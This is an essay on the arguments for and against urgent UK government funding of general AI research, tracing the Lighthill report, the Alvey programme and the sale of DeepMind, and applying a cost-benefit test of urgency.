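# Arguments for and against urgent UK government investment in general AI research

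## What the arguments claim, and what would make them urgent

Since 1973 scientists, officials and ministers have argued about whether the British state should pay for research towards machines with general intelligence, and how soon. Supporters call the research a national priority, usually for one or more of four reasons: its social benefits, economic competitiveness, national security, and the risk to society from systems that nobody controls. Opponents reply that the research can wait, that private companies will do it anyway, or that Britain has more to gain from using AI than from inventing it.

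### The terms, and the trouble with one of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people at nearly all such work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, often measured in GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Training an advanced model takes a great deal of compute, and *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, puts the cost of training one above £1 billion.

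The definition of AGI above is a working one that many people would reject. The term at first covered any task a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. Most researchers dropped the physical tasks when robotics fell behind computing, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions now in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". A stricter definition requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another requires only that AI can automate nearly all of AI research, and so speed up the development of its own successors. Yet another is based on AI's effects,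 and requires a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The survey is old for this field and neither date deserves much weight now, but the 69-year gap between two similar-sounding milestones shows why anyone quoting a date should also give the definition.

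Some critics think no definition of general AI will work. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, denies that general intelligence exists at all, in people or machines. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more technically to the term "human-level", because people differ enormously and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed budget of time or tools for the comparison. Sarma and colleagues concede part of this, but answer that "every task, at expert level" remains a coherent target even if AI is brilliant at some things and poor at others. Progress towards it is harder to judge, because a system that beats people in 80 per cent of domains may be nearly there or far off, depending on the other 20 per cent. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to set a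 standard measure in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which splits cognition into ten domains and adapts psychologists' tests to score them. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the models, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each fit the term to their own plans. Governments make important decisions based on what they suppose AGI will bring, as the computer scientist Mitchell (2024) observed in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and said the state must take the possibility seriously.

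That seems defensible. A vague target would be a problem in a research contract, because nobody could tell when the contractor had delivered, but it matters less in an argument about danger. Sarma and colleagues note that systems short of AGI on any definition could still cause serious harm in cybersecurity or biology. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is widely used, and when it visibly affects the economy. Safety officials need to watch for a capability's first appearance, while a jobs minister can usually wait for evidence of its economic effects.

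### Four reasons to spend

The social argument for investment is the most familiar. William Hague, the former Conservative leader, wrote in his foreword to the Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy*, a policy paper published under the last Conservative government, that AI could change how Britain teaches children and tackles crime, and could lead to new medical treatments and technology against climate change. The present government makes the same argument about public services, for instance in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Sceptics do not deny this potential, but Lawrence, Neff and colleagues complain in *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* that neither the technology nor the policy is addressing social needs as it should. Shearer and Davies warn in *Code Dependency* (2025) that Labour's wish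 for an "AI superpower" may strengthen the technology monopolies and push public benefit aside.

The competitiveness argument is that the UK risks falling behind other countries. The Council on Geostrategy claims that a country with older methods of production could once compensate with more capital and labour, but that innovation now moves too fast for this, so countries that fall behind face long-term decline. Its main historical example is the Soviet Union, which stagnated even though its engineers matched the West's. That example supports spreading computers through an economy at least as well as it supports inventing them. A narrower version of the worry is easier to defend. ai@cam points out that British businesses which depend on foreign AI can lose access to it, or find that the supplier has changed it. The Cambridge computer scientist Lawrence (2026), in *Time to Reset*, objects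 to the whole idea of a "race" because it implies a single winner. He thinks a country that hosts a frontier laboratory but fails to spread the technology captures almost none of the value.

The security case concerns military deterrence and dependence on outside suppliers. The Council on Geostrategy expects deterrence to rest on computing power and an information advantage as much as on weapons. ai@cam compares AI supply to vaccine supply during the pandemic. Having AstraZeneca make vaccines in Britain helped when other countries restricted exports, but AI is more exposed than vaccines because a supplier or an attacker can interrupt it remotely and at once, which would immediately affect hospitals that use it for diagnosis.

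The last reason is the risk of harm to everyone, whichever country builds the system. This includes loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Narayan named two concerns of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 to test frontier models: loss of control and the chance that AI helps someone make chemical or biological weapons. People who hold this reason want the state to spend money, but some of them would be alarmed if it spent the money on building more powerful AI.

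The other reasons can also conflict. As ai@cam observes, the economically efficient choice may be a foreign supplier whose control over the system creates a security problem, and competitive pressure may push ministers towards partnerships with companies that are not accountable to British voters.

### Building, adopting and testing

Governments can fund work to build general AI, to help firms and public services adopt existing AI, or to test AI for danger. Ministers tend to announce these together. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October ahead of the Budget, included an extra £120 million for testing at AISI, £70 million for adoption through a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and a further £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. The Fund comes closest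 to building general AI, but investing in companies is still some way from a state programme to create AGI. Much of what governments call AI research is even further from one. The £8 million OpenBind project, for example, makes datasets for drug discovery.

A good reason for one of these activities may not support the others. A health service that wants shorter hospital waiting lists can pursue them with a model rented from an American company, so the social benefit is first a reason to adopt AI. The case for Britain building the model needs a further premise, perhaps that the foreign supplier will charge too much or might cut Britain off. ai@cam (2026) asks what would make nurses, schoolteachers and small business owners better at their jobs, and finds that government has many policies for supplying AI but no strategy for demand.

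Security is a reason to build some AI systems in Britain, but not all of them. ai@cam accepts that Britain may need its own systems for certain functions in defence or the democratic process, and recommends a position within international networks for most of the rest. Fear of uncontrolled AI is a reason for testing, which requires expert staff and access to other developers' models, but does not obviously require a British model. A supporter of domestic building could answer that a country with no developers of its own has little leverage over developers elsewhere. That is a fair point about bargaining power, but the supporter would also need evidence that a British laboratory would be more careful than a foreign one.

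The activities do support each other. AI skill cannot be "banked", as ai@cam puts it, because models improve through use and companies need customers. The brief gives the example of Tract, a British AI platform that closed after two years. Its founders described the home market as "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". Paying such a company to build a product with no likely buyer would have been a poor use of public money.

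### Why states fund research, and why they may wait

The standard economic case dates from Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, which argues that research produces information, and that information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. It also costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a firm finds, after long tests, that a metal withstands high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for that property benefits, and so does a rival who tests related metals, but no workable patent law would let the firm charge all of them. The firm therefore earns less than the discovery is worth to society, and does less research than society would want.

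Risk makes this worse because a firm cannot properly insure itself against failed research. A policy that paid out on failure would weaken the firm's incentive to succeed. Large corporations can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect remedy. He expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results serve mainly as raw material for other research, and he concluded that government or some other body outside the profit system had to pay for part of it. Richard Nelson, who had made a similar case in 1959, later judged in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* that its main point still held, namely that nobody can predict which inventions basic research will make possible, and the range is often large. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) applied the reasoning to computing, reviewed the theoretical objections,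 and still presumed that markets alone spend too little on research.

It is less clear that this argument justifies a public attempt at AGI. Government money paid for much of early computing, at Bletchley Park and through the Pentagon, but private investors now drive AI, as the Council on Geostrategy acknowledges. The risk evidently does not deter firms that spend a billion pounds on training a model. The argument works better for British firms, which draw on smaller capital markets, and for safety testing and open research, whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. But benefits that spread beyond a firm can also spread abroad. British officials appraise spending by its value to UK society, which gives them some reason to let other countries pay.

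The case for waiting draws on *The Green Book 2026*, the Treasury's guidance on how officials should judge spending. One of its methods, real options analysis, values the freedom to change course when new information arrives. It suits projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, and an attempt at AGI is both. The guidance also requires officials to correct for optimism bias, the well-documented tendency of public projects to cost more, take longer and deliver less than planners expect. Ordinary delay also loses little value. At the Treasury's discount rate of 3.5 per cent, a benefit of £1,000 that arrives a year late is worth £966, so delaying a whole project by a year reduces its net value by about 3.4 per cent. Anyone who calls the project urgent must show that a year's delay would cause some loss beyond that.

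Sarma and colleagues set out the usual argument for urgency. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, early preparation will still have produced useful experts and test facilities. They also give the counterargument that funding for speculative scenarios takes money from present needs, and that pointing to a catastrophe can justify almost any budget. Arrow noted that nobody knows at the start of an inquiry which line of work is best, and he favoured funding a wide variety of studies and dropping the weaker ones as results came in. A government can take this middle course without making one large commitment.

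### A test of urgency

To call a project important is to say that it is worth doing at some point. To call it urgent is to say that acting now beats acting later. For a project that already looks worthwhile, spending now beats waiting a year if

p × m × L > c

Here p is the chance that the year's delay causes an irreversible loss, L is the size of that loss, and m is the share of it that public money could avert. The extra cost of committing early, before another year's evidence is available, is c.

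In this invented example, p is 5 per cent, m is 10 per cent and L is £50 billion. The expected loss from delay is then £2.5 billion, and public money could avert a tenth of it, or £250 million. The project is a £500 million commitment, with a 30 per cent chance that a year's evidence would redirect the money. If misdirected money is entirely wasted, c is £150 million. The benefit of acting is larger, so the government should act. If p were 2 per cent instead, the benefit would fall to £100 million and the government should wait. The benefit equals c when p is 3 per cent, which is £150 million divided by £5 billion (m times L). Officials call this threshold a switching value, and *The Green Book 2026* requires them to calculate one for their preferred option.

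Most mistakes in this kind of reasoning concern p and m. The chance that AI one day causes a disaster is not p, because much of that danger may be the same whether Britain starts this year or next. An advocate has to name what would be lost through the delay itself, such as the chance to keep a company out of foreign hands or to have a defence ready before an attack. The value of m may be tiny where American or Chinese firms make the decisive choices. It can even be negative, because spending early makes things worse if the feared loss is loss of control and the money would speed up the building of systems that nobody knows how to control.

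The test also gives different answers for different activities, so it has to be run separately for each. Expertise in testing is useful in almost any future, which keeps c low. A large investment in one way of building AGI has a high c, because it could lose its value if methods change.

This calculation is weakest when the loss, L, is very large. If the loss is £5 trillion, the switching value drops to 0.03 per cent, and nobody can estimate a probability that small well enough to tell it from zero or from one per cent. In its guidance, the Treasury asks officials to consider rare, extreme outcomes "proportionately" and acknowledges that the usual ranges often miss them, but this is not much help. In such cases the calculation mostly helps identify which number the two sides disagree about.

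### Britain in late 2026

Participants in a July 2025 ai@cam workshop rated Britain strong in research, talent, chip design and regulation, but weak in compute, developing large general-purpose models, chip manufacture and finance for growing companies. Energy for AI training costs more in Britain than anywhere else in Europe. By the time of the workshop, the government's AI commitments came to roughly £2 billion, while France announced more than €100 billion that year.

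Britain can test AI models through AISI, which the government is willing to enlarge. The leading developers are mostly American, and the government works with several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, through non-binding memoranda. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in HM Treasury's October announcement. But the new AI Biosecurity Lab he welcomed in the same statement will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

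## 1973 to 1990: the Lighthill report and the Alvey programme

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving a growing number of grant applications for artificial intelligence research. Its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's view of the field. In September 1971 he approached James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, who was famous for his work on fluids and had never worked on AI. Lighthill read the literature and questioned researchers for two months. He billed for 39 days at £12.60 a day, a total of £491.40, according to archival records cited in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

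The review was less independent than it looked. Edinburgh, which had one of the two main British groups (the other was at Sussex), was pressing for a PDP-10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. Agar shows that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls quite strong. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the Council published it the next year with replies from four academics. The whole volume, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), is known as the *Lighthill Report*.

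### The bridge that failed

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which covered machines for particular jobs such as reading print, translating documents or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system, so that biologists and psychologists could test the models against experiments. Category B was the "bridge" between them. He called it building robots, but included any program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, such as a chess program. This was the work closest to general intelligence. Without it, Lighthill thought, AI was not a single subject, only independent work in engineering and biology.

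In a 1965 report for the Council, Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group, had already drawn a map very similar to Lighthill's. Agar describes Michie's diagram as a dumb-bell with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them.

Lighthill was disappointed by some of the work in every area, and by almost all of it in the bridge area. Programs did well when programmers gave them detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject, but programs meant to be general did badly. His best example of success was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. It owed its results to careful study of how particular structures show up in the data. After 25 years of work, chess programs played like a decent county club player, and even that skill came largely from people, who had written the formula the programs used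 to score positions. Robots with a camera and a mechanical hand needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart objects of markedly different shapes.

Respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and one beyond the human level by 2000. He thought the general-purpose program "as remote as ever". He discussed one apparent counterexample, a program by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on a table and carry out instructions to stack them. Lighthill admired it greatly, but pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a table top. He expected any attempt at a wider subject to run into the combinatorial explosion.

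### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill, "as a mathematician", singled out this difficulty above the rest. If a program must choose among b options at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. With 30 options at each of 10 steps, there are 30^10, or about 5.9 × 10^14, sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need roughly 19 years to check them all.

Faster hardware helps less than one would expect. A machine a thousand times faster finishes the same search in about a week, but lengthening the problem from 10 steps to 12 multiplies the number of sequences by 900 and brings the search time back up to 17 years.

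A program can avoid this by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that discards most options without examining them. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote one of the replies, gave the example of going first to London to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. If a heuristic leaves three options out of 30 at each step, there are only 59,049 sequences and the slower machine finishes in a fraction of a second. But the rule may discard the best answer. Lighthill complained that people had to supply the rules, so most of the intelligence was theirs. It remained unclear whether a machine could ever find heuristics for itself. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, the bridge's main defender in the volume, admitted that no solution was in sight, but he did not think anyone could prove it impossible.

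### The replies

Sutherland, of the University of Sussex, wanted the B in Lighthill's category B to stand for "basic". Researchers in this area were looking for the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not the brain used them and whether or not they saved money. He thought that the other two categories depended on its ideas and the people it trained. He also defended the work on robots, because researchers discovered how messy most visual information is, and how much people had unknowingly tidied data before giving it to a computer, only when they fed real camera images into a machine.

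Michie made a similar point with wind tunnels. He argued that the link between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, and that wind tunnels are test equipment. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature* that February, described AI's missing counterpart to aerodynamics as a systematic theory of intelligent processes, wherever they occur. In his reply in the Council's volume, Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, though he listed several of them among his influences. Michie also argued on economic grounds that machines able to understand what their users wanted would relieve programmers of work and let Britain attempt more complex applications in competition with other countries.

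The other two respondents gave him less support. Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill and doubted that AI deserved credit for all the programming techniques its defenders claimed. He thought it would be as disastrous to give AI "privileged access to the money tap" as to decide that it was a bad thing and should get no support. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical psychologist at Edinburgh, accepted the criticism of the technology but valued AI because it forced people to write down theories of human thought exactly. He suggested calling the resulting subject "cognitive science" and feared that automation developed without regard to it would injure society. This is the closest the volume comes to an argument from risk.

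Security hardly came up. Lighthill noted that the American military paid for AI research in the United States and that several British researchers had told him they wanted their own research to stay civilian.

The argument reached television in June 1973, in the BBC series *Controversy*. In each programme, a speaker defended a provocative thesis before a panel of opponents and an audience at the Royal Institution (Cole, 2017). The listing for Lighthill's programme, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, names three opponents: Michie, the American computer scientist John McCarthy, and Richard Gregory, a Bristol neuropsychologist who had left Edinburgh. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), begin with Sutherland's point that AI studies intellectual mechanisms for their own sake, and that Lighthill had not recognised this even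 as a claim to refute. They also compare the role of chess in AI to that of the fruit fly in genetics, and McCarthy wanted to ask Lighthill whether he would do genetics on elephants.

McCarthy gave his fullest answer to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics existed to reduce it. He also pointed out that Lighthill was wrong to assume that the quality of a chess program lay in its formula for scoring positions. The first people to write such programs had assumed the same, and only experiments revealed that programs usually lost because they had failed to examine the right line of play.

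Yet McCarthy conceded that too many researchers were happy to make a computer do something new without finding out why it worked, and that some had published predictions based on mistaken general schemes. He himself bet £250 that a computer would beat the Scottish chess master David Levy in a match by 1978, and lost.

### What happened to the money

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and he removed all comments on particular British projects from the published version. His report could still do damage, and the Chilton Computing archive's preface to Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. The foreign reaction was quick. Agar lists a protest letter that Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten other Americans sent to Flowers in May 1973.

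Histories of AI often treat the report as a major cause of an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. The size of the slump is less certain than the term implies, partly because much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Michie was still complaining about the report in the 1980s. Lighthill told the Council's successor body in 1982 that he had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, since his report had let the university reorganise the work and move Michie "to the sidelines".

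Other evidence suggests that the field shrank but was far from extinct. Edinburgh still had an artificial intelligence department in 1983, and the electronics company GEC chose it as a research partner. But Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed the field in 1982 and, according to Agar, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, a sign that the department had not been well supported. Some of the field's weakness also predated the report. Sutherland wrote in August 1972 that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. AI researchers also had critics besides Lighthill. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, found that their publicity and light teaching loads had made them enemies in other departments.

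### Was Lighthill right?

Lighthill was right about the methods of his day. The general problem-solving programs of the time never scaled up. He reported a consensus that nobody would build a highly general, self-organising system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and nobody did. The United States also failed, despite an effort that Michie estimated was at least twenty times Britain's. It is hard to believe that a crash programme in Edinburgh would have done better, so a minister who declined to fund one in 1973 made a sound decision.

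Lighthill's evidence concerned existing methods, but he drew conclusions from it about a whole line of research. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", and he expected learning from examples to work in speech only for very small vocabularies, such as the ten digits. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used examples to train a neural network to read handwritten American postal codes. Nobody could have promised that result in 1973, but the purpose of basic research is to find better methods, and it was the part of the field he judged most harshly in his survey.

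Sutherland made a more modest proposal in the same volume. Though enthusiastic, he advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million straight away, because Britain lacked the people to use it. He wanted the Council to send young researchers to American laboratories and bring them back, attract some Americans, buy a compatible computer, and support any really capable individual generously for five to seven years. This would have cost little if the field had made no progress, and would have given Britain trained people if it had. The case for an early attempt to build general AI fails the urgency test, but the case for keeping a small group of researchers passes fairly easily, because a country can buy a computer in a year but takes much longer to train people who can do something new with it.

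### Japan announces a new generation

In 1972 Lighthill cited with approval a new £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly, as an example of research properly tied to a practical problem. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. This project was much closer to Lighthill's category B, and it alarmed British industry. Earlier generations of computers had relied on valves, transistors and then increasingly dense chips. The new machines would run many processors in parallel and use programming languages based on formal logic.

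British computer companies asked the government for a response, and it set up a committee under John Alvey, an engineer at British Telecom, which reported in September 1982. As ministers summarised it for Parliament (Hansard, 1983), the committee argued that Britain's information technology industry had to hold its place in world markets, that the necessary research was too large for any one company, and that firms, universities and government laboratories should therefore do it together. It proposed four areas of research: software engineering, very large-scale integration (putting huge numbers of circuits on a chip), the interface between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a more respectable name for AI.

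The programme seemed inconsistent with Margaret Thatcher's politics. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, asked why a government that believed in competition and opposed picking winners had picked four technologies and told competitors to collaborate. When Lord Trefgarne presented the plan to the House of Lords in April 1983, he said that Japan was making a major national effort, which individual companies could not be expected to match. Asked how much the Japanese were spending, he had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report.

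The research would cost about £350 million over five years. Universities would do £50 million of it at the state's expense, and companies the remaining £300 million, for which the state would pay half. That made £200 million of public money:

£50 million + (50% × £300 million) = £200 million

The committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects, which would have raised the public share to about £234 million. Ministers refused because they feared that a company paying only a tenth would do research "just for the sake of research". Their concern about commitment was reasonable, but Arrow thought companies would neglect research with no immediate buyer. The government also said that the money would not add to departments' existing allocations over the planning period, so much of Alvey's funding was redirected from other uses.

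Hansard records no separate sum for knowledge-based systems in the government's statement. They were included in the programme because of a meeting held in September 1982 by the old Council, now the Science and Engineering Research Council. The Council accepted the meeting's findings, which ended the long period of weak support that followed the Lighthill report. AI regained its funding largely on the promise of practical use, and Lighthill would not have objected to the early projects, which were all advanced automation. Hansard (1984) records that GEC and Edinburgh were working on a system to turn a design into a finished product with as little human intervention as possible. The computer company ICL and the Department of Health and Social Security planned to help the public understand complex legislation, and Plessey wanted a word processor that took dictation.

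### What the fear of Japan bought

Flowers, who had commissioned Lighthill's report, was one of the programme's sharper critics in the Lords, though he called himself an enthusiast for Alvey. He described the programme as "a direct response" to the Japanese plans, and thought it focused too much on pushing technology out and too little on whether anyone would use it. He gave the example of optical fibre, saying that Britain had more installed per head than any other country, with the United States second and Japan third, but that the order was reversed for manufacturing capacity. Japan built for export, while British firms built for British Telecom. He made a similar complaint about chips, saying that Plessey was putting £50 million into components for military radar while Japan was investing about four times as much in components for the commercial market.

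Flowers also wanted at least twice as many graduates in the field over the next five years, and said that too many of the best had already left for America. The government had paid for some new lecturers and student places, but when another peer asked in 1983 whether it would fund the 780 extra graduates that Alvey recommended, Trefgarne promised to write to him.

Brian Oakley, who directed the programme from 1983 to 1987, wrote in *Look Back in Alvey* that it had improved collaboration between universities and industry and created a pool of highly skilled technologists. But its overall impact was apparently "less than optimal", and he concluded that support for research and development could not build a high-technology industry on its own. Alvey's stated purpose was to keep the industry competitive, but within three years of its scheduled end in June 1988, the Japanese company Fujitsu had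 bought 80 per cent of ICL, and GEC and the German company Siemens had taken over Plessey. Both takeovers preceded the government's official evaluation, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991). Nobody can say how British firms would have fared without Alvey, and they might have done worse.

The Fifth Generation project was a poor guide to the threat from Japan. It ended in 1992 with working prototypes that hardly anyone bought, because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that specialised machines were not worth the trouble. Flowers had urged Alvey to follow Japan further into the programming languages on which the project depended, and Britain was probably lucky not to follow his advice fully. The Japanese threat to British electronics was real, but it came from companies that were better at manufacturing and exporting. Fear of Japan persuaded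 a reluctant government to fund research that Britain had neglected, and some of that money trained people who were useful whatever Japan did. But that fear was much less help in deciding what British industry needed.

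## 2010 to 2022: the sale of DeepMind and the first official mention of AGI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, twenty-two years after the Alvey programme ended. Private investors were now funding a British attempt at the goal Lighthill had thought remote. Fortune records that DeepMind's mission was "solving intelligence" and then using it to solve everything else. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, reports that Hassabis recalled nothing in the field working at the time. Hassabis also thought that American companies were overlooking British talent, and that DeepMind would have the field to itself for four or five years.

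DeepMind's first notable success was a program that learned to play old Atari video games by trial and error, and played some of them better than people. The programmers gave it a method of learning instead of the hand-written rules that Lighthill had complained about.

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, but did not give a price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (AFP, 2014) mentioned reports of between $400 million and $500 million. The Guardian first printed $400 million (£242 million) and then changed it to £400 million ($650 million), the figure most British writers have used since. Facebook had also wanted to buy the company. Fortune reported that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook, but according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (USI, 2014), analysts quoted at the time thought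 Google had offered better terms.

The British government hardly reacted to the sale. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, found no formal government statement on it and only one mention of DeepMind in Hansard that year, in a House of Lords debate on research spending in July. Neither Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, nor his party colleague Vince Cable, the business secretary, objected, according to *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution* (Dunn, 2026). A year earlier, the same government had named robotics and autonomous systems as one of eight technologies in which it expected Britain to lead the world.

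### The lost-ownership argument

Many people now regard the sale as a national mistake. They argue that Britain trained the researchers and hosted the company through its riskiest years, then let an American firm take the ownership, the profits and the power to decide what DeepMind builds. The investor Ian Hogarth wrote in *AI Nationalism* in 2018 that he found it hard to believe Britain would not be better off with an independent DeepMind. Dunn points out that DeepMind's intellectual property belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, in California.

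The claim about training is only partly true. Hassabis studied at Cambridge and University College London, but Legg came from New Zealand and earned his doctorate in Switzerland. Hogarth notes that DeepMind's first investors came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong.

Britain also kept much of the benefit. DeepMind's headquarters stayed in London, where Hassabis says it has thousands of researchers. According to a count cited by the AI Now Institute, Britain's share of the 100 most-cited recent AI papers was 7.2 per cent with DeepMind and 1.9 per cent without it. The difference is an alarming sign of how much British strength in AI had come to depend on one company, but it also shows how much research an American owner was funding in London. In 2021 DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, along with over 350,000 predicted structures that any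 scientist could use.

Universities lost people to DeepMind. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College told MPs in 2016 that firms like DeepMind were "hoovering up quality people". A British-owned DeepMind would presumably have hired the same people.

The sale gave up no profits for years, because DeepMind made none. Its accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. However, the value of the company may have risen sharply. By 2018 Hogarth was wondering whether Google would sell DeepMind for $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is more than seven times the $650 million sale price that The Guardian reported.

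The argument is strongest on control. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more autonomy, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. If a British minister had wanted DeepMind to give hospitals priority or to slow down, they could only have asked. The founders at least got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the sale, whereas ministers had not asked for anything.

### What a British owner could have supplied

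Clegg told Dunn that he has no regrets. In his view, America offered the founders the quickest way to get the computing power and capital they needed, and London kept the "intellectual capital". Clegg has worked in the technology industry for most of his career since, including seven years as a lobbyist for Facebook, but DeepMind also gave access to compute as a reason for selling.

Hogarth concedes much of this. He estimates that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018, when investors rarely put such sums into companies without revenue, and he thinks selling was probably the founders' most ambitious option. His estimate now looks low, because the debt that Alphabet wrote off in 2019 equals nearly half of the £2.3 billion that the British government says it invested in AI of all kinds between 2014 and 2021. The state could have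 provided the money only by committing a large part of its AI spending to one company during severe cuts. It would also have needed enough computers, and Britain fell from third in the world for computing capacity in 2005 to tenth by 2023.

Hindsight also makes it easy to single out DeepMind. In the two years before the summer of 2016, other American companies bought two more British AI firms. Microsoft paid about $250 million for SwiftKey, which made a predictive keyboard, and Twitter reportedly paid $150 million for Magic Pony, which worked on images. Few people call either sale a tragedy. An official in 2014 would have needed a way to tell DeepMind from the others before its success at Go, or enough money to back them all and a willingness to accept that most would disappoint.

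That does not excuse the government's silence. A takeover shows how delay can make a loss irreversible, because a government that declines to buy a company one year may find that nobody will sell it the next. At very little cost, the government could have employed a few people who understood what DeepMind was attempting and could have told ministers what they might ask Google for.

### Whether ministers could have intervened

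Ministers had weak powers over mergers in 2014. The Enterprise Act 2002 let them review one on national security grounds, but usually only if the deal produced a large market share or the target's British turnover exceeded £70 million, and DeepMind had hardly any revenue.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came into force in January 2022, removed those thresholds. Buyers must notify the government before taking control of certain companies in 17 sensitive fields, including AI, and ministers can attach conditions to a deal, block it or unwind it. The duty to notify covers AI only for advanced robotics, cyber security, or identifying objects, people or events. The sale of DeepMind might not have required notification, because its software was learning to play Atari games, but ministers can also call in deals that fall outside the duty.

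Ministers could therefore have reviewed a sale like DeepMind's under the new law, but they could have stopped it only for reasons of national security, not because of lost profits or the wish for a national champion. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) says ministers would use these powers against "a small number of potentially concerning actors", a description that does not fit Google well. Ministers do scrutinise American buyers, though. In April 2021 they used the older Act to order a national security review of a bid by the American chip company Nvidia for Arm, the Cambridge chip designer.

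Approval with conditions seems the most likely outcome. The obvious condition, requiring Google to keep the research in London, would have gained Britain nothing, since Google kept it there anyway. A right for the government to test DeepMind's systems would have been more valuable, but nobody in government was asking for one in 2014. Blocking the sale without providing British funding might have left the country with a poorer laboratory or with founders who moved abroad, because DeepMind would still have needed money for computers. The Act cannot undo the sale now, because it does not cover deals completed before November 2020.

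### What the official reviews said about general AI

In 2016 MPs asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and it could not produce one. This prompted the inquiry behind the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). Committee members visited DeepMind that June, three months after its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

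The MPs discussed general AI briefly. They wrote that it "has not yet been developed", that people disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible, and that some of AI's more transformational effects "might still be decades away". They also quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. They cited DeepMind's sale, without regret, as an example of Britain's success in starting AI companies.

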